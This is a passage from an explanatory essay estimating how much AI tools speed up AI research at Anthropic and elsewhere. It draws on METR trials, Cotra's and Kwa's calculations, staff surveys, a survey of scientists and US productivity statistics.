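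The model assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa found that changing this assumption has surprisingly little effect on the estimated rise in researchers' output. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would spend less time coding, so AI would have to make coding more than 20 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code. That would free so much time for other work that their output would still rise about 2.75 times. If code is a very good substitute, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, so AI would only have to make it about four times as fast, and their output would rise about 3.1 times.

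The quality of the code matters more than the amount. AI may mostly speed up the writing of low-stakes code, or use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten programmers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines for tasks on which they could use AI as for tasks on which they couldn't, though the margin of error was wide.

| Assumption about the code | Gain in research output per person |
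|---|---|
| All of it is as useful and concise as before | about 2.8 times |
| AI speeds up low-stakes code more than other code | 2.3 to 2.7 times |
| The same, and AI code is 1.83 times as long | 1.8 to 2.1 times |

Researchers also build things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how the tasks in a project depend on each other. Some may write more code than is useful because coding with AI is fun. Kwa's central estimate, accounting for all this, is about 2.5 times, but others at METR disagree with the argument. If AI code were 1.5 times as long and half of it were worthless, the eightfold increase would shrink to about 2.7-fold, and research output per person would rise only about 1.6 times.

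Research as a whole speeds up by less than that, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed rises roughly with labour to the power 0.55. If each researcher becomes 2.8 times as productive, research becomes about 1.8 times as fast, and a 2.5-fold gain makes it about 1.7 times as fast. An earlier essay, *My picture of the present in AI*, made a larger deduction for similar reasons, estimating that making engineers 1.6 times as fast would speed up overall AI progress by only 15% to 20%.

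### Working backwards from a doubling

Cotra does the calculation in the other direction and asks how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Suppose better algorithms normally supply half of the progress and extra training compute supplies the other half. If training compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

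½ + (3 × ½) = 2

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, they must work nine times as fast to triple the pace of progress. Cotra puts the required speedup at four to nine times at the start of the acceleration. The requirement then rises because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, and Cotra roughly estimates it at ten times for November. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

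Cotra's estimate of ten is much higher than Kwa's 2.5, partly because Kwa used figures for the spring and counted only help with coding. But by Cotra's method, making researchers 2.5 times as fast would make overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. So either AI became far more useful to researchers between the spring and the autumn, or it caused less of the twofold speed-up than Cotra assumes.

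The staff's own estimates are not reliable enough to decide between these. In the early-2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised its staff survey for its small sample, its wording and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's concern there was that the survey was weak evidence that AI was *not* transforming research.

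Cotra stresses that a tenfold gain would be as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside, not as if each had nine more colleagues. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much. If that is right, AI is already providing speed that more people could not, though not superhuman insight.

### Who chooses what to do

Favaro and Clark write that people supply the goal and Claude can often work out the method. In research, they write, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. The length of software task that models can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, has been doubling about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven months. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks two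 years later. But Favaro and Clark say that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor.

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed that AI companies regularly publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee it and how they divide their computing power. By the first measure, Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

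Judgement is a weak point for AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update to METR's measurements, included tasks that have no automatic check. One was to design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

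Those results seem to conflict with TasteVal, where the best model chose AI experiments more efficiently than human experts did. But hiding the scoring method made models much less efficient there too. AI seems able to choose good steps towards a precisely defined goal, but much less able to decide which goals are worth pursuing.

By late 2026, neither people nor AI could have kept up Anthropic's pace alone. If METR's guess is right, most of the speed-up would disappear without AI. People are still needed to choose research directions reliably and to do the most important work in training. Adding skilled researchers would presumably still help a great deal, so progress remains human-driven in that sense, but AI increasingly does the work that is speeding up.

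Models that have worse judgement than good researchers, but do well-defined work very fast, seem to have been enough to speed up their own development. The speed-up so far did not require a superintelligence, and it probably did not require a self-sustaining loop either, since the loop was still below the 15% threshold in the spring.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

An AI company could double its pace of research without a noticeable change in the rest of the economy. Using AI to speed up AI research requires only capabilities that help find better AI algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow, while most jobs require broad ones.

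An AI might become excellent at making training code run faster without getting better at managing a warehouse or negotiating a contract. The effect on the economy depends on how much of the improvement carries over to other tasks.

AI's capabilities can also be too narrow for the self-improvement loop, because any kind of algorithmic improvement that AI cannot help with limits overall progress. AI that does little for customers also brings in less revenue to spend on chips.

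METR's twofold figure concerns well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to broader ability uncertain. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. The mathematical proofs of 2026 show that the gains reach beyond AI research, but computers can check proofs too. Much other work gives slower and vaguer feedback. For example, a company may take two years to find out whether a new product was a good idea.

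### Hours saved and ideas left waiting

Scientists outside AI companies report a much smaller speed-up. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week on average.

Someone who can now do 40 hours of work in 33 could get about 21% more done. That is a large gain for a new tool, but far from a doubling. The estimate may also be too high, since the scientists estimated their own savings, as the programmers in METR's trial did.

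About 41% of the scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Suppose a laboratory used to think of ten promising ideas a year and could test all ten. If AI helps it think of 20 and it can now test 12, it makes 20% more progress, but its backlog grows by eight ideas a year. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking, which fits the weak-link argument.

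A growing backlog has one benefit, which is that scientists have more ideas to choose from. If they can tell which ideas are best, they can test those first, and each experiment may teach them more. But the experiments still take as long as before.

Productivity growth in the wider US economy did not pick up during the year in which Anthropic's models seem to have improved twice as fast. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the past two years, and only slightly above the average of 1.9% a year since 1988 that Erdil and Barnett cite.

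This doesn't contradict METR. AI researchers are a tiny share of American workers, so doubling their speed would barely affect the national figure directly, and other companies need time to adopt what they produce. Productivity also depends on many things besides AI. The figure does show that the acceleration at Anthropic had not yet spread to the wider economy. Output per hour takes about 33 years to double at 2.1% a year, whereas the whole economy would double in under three years at 30% a year, which Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive growth.
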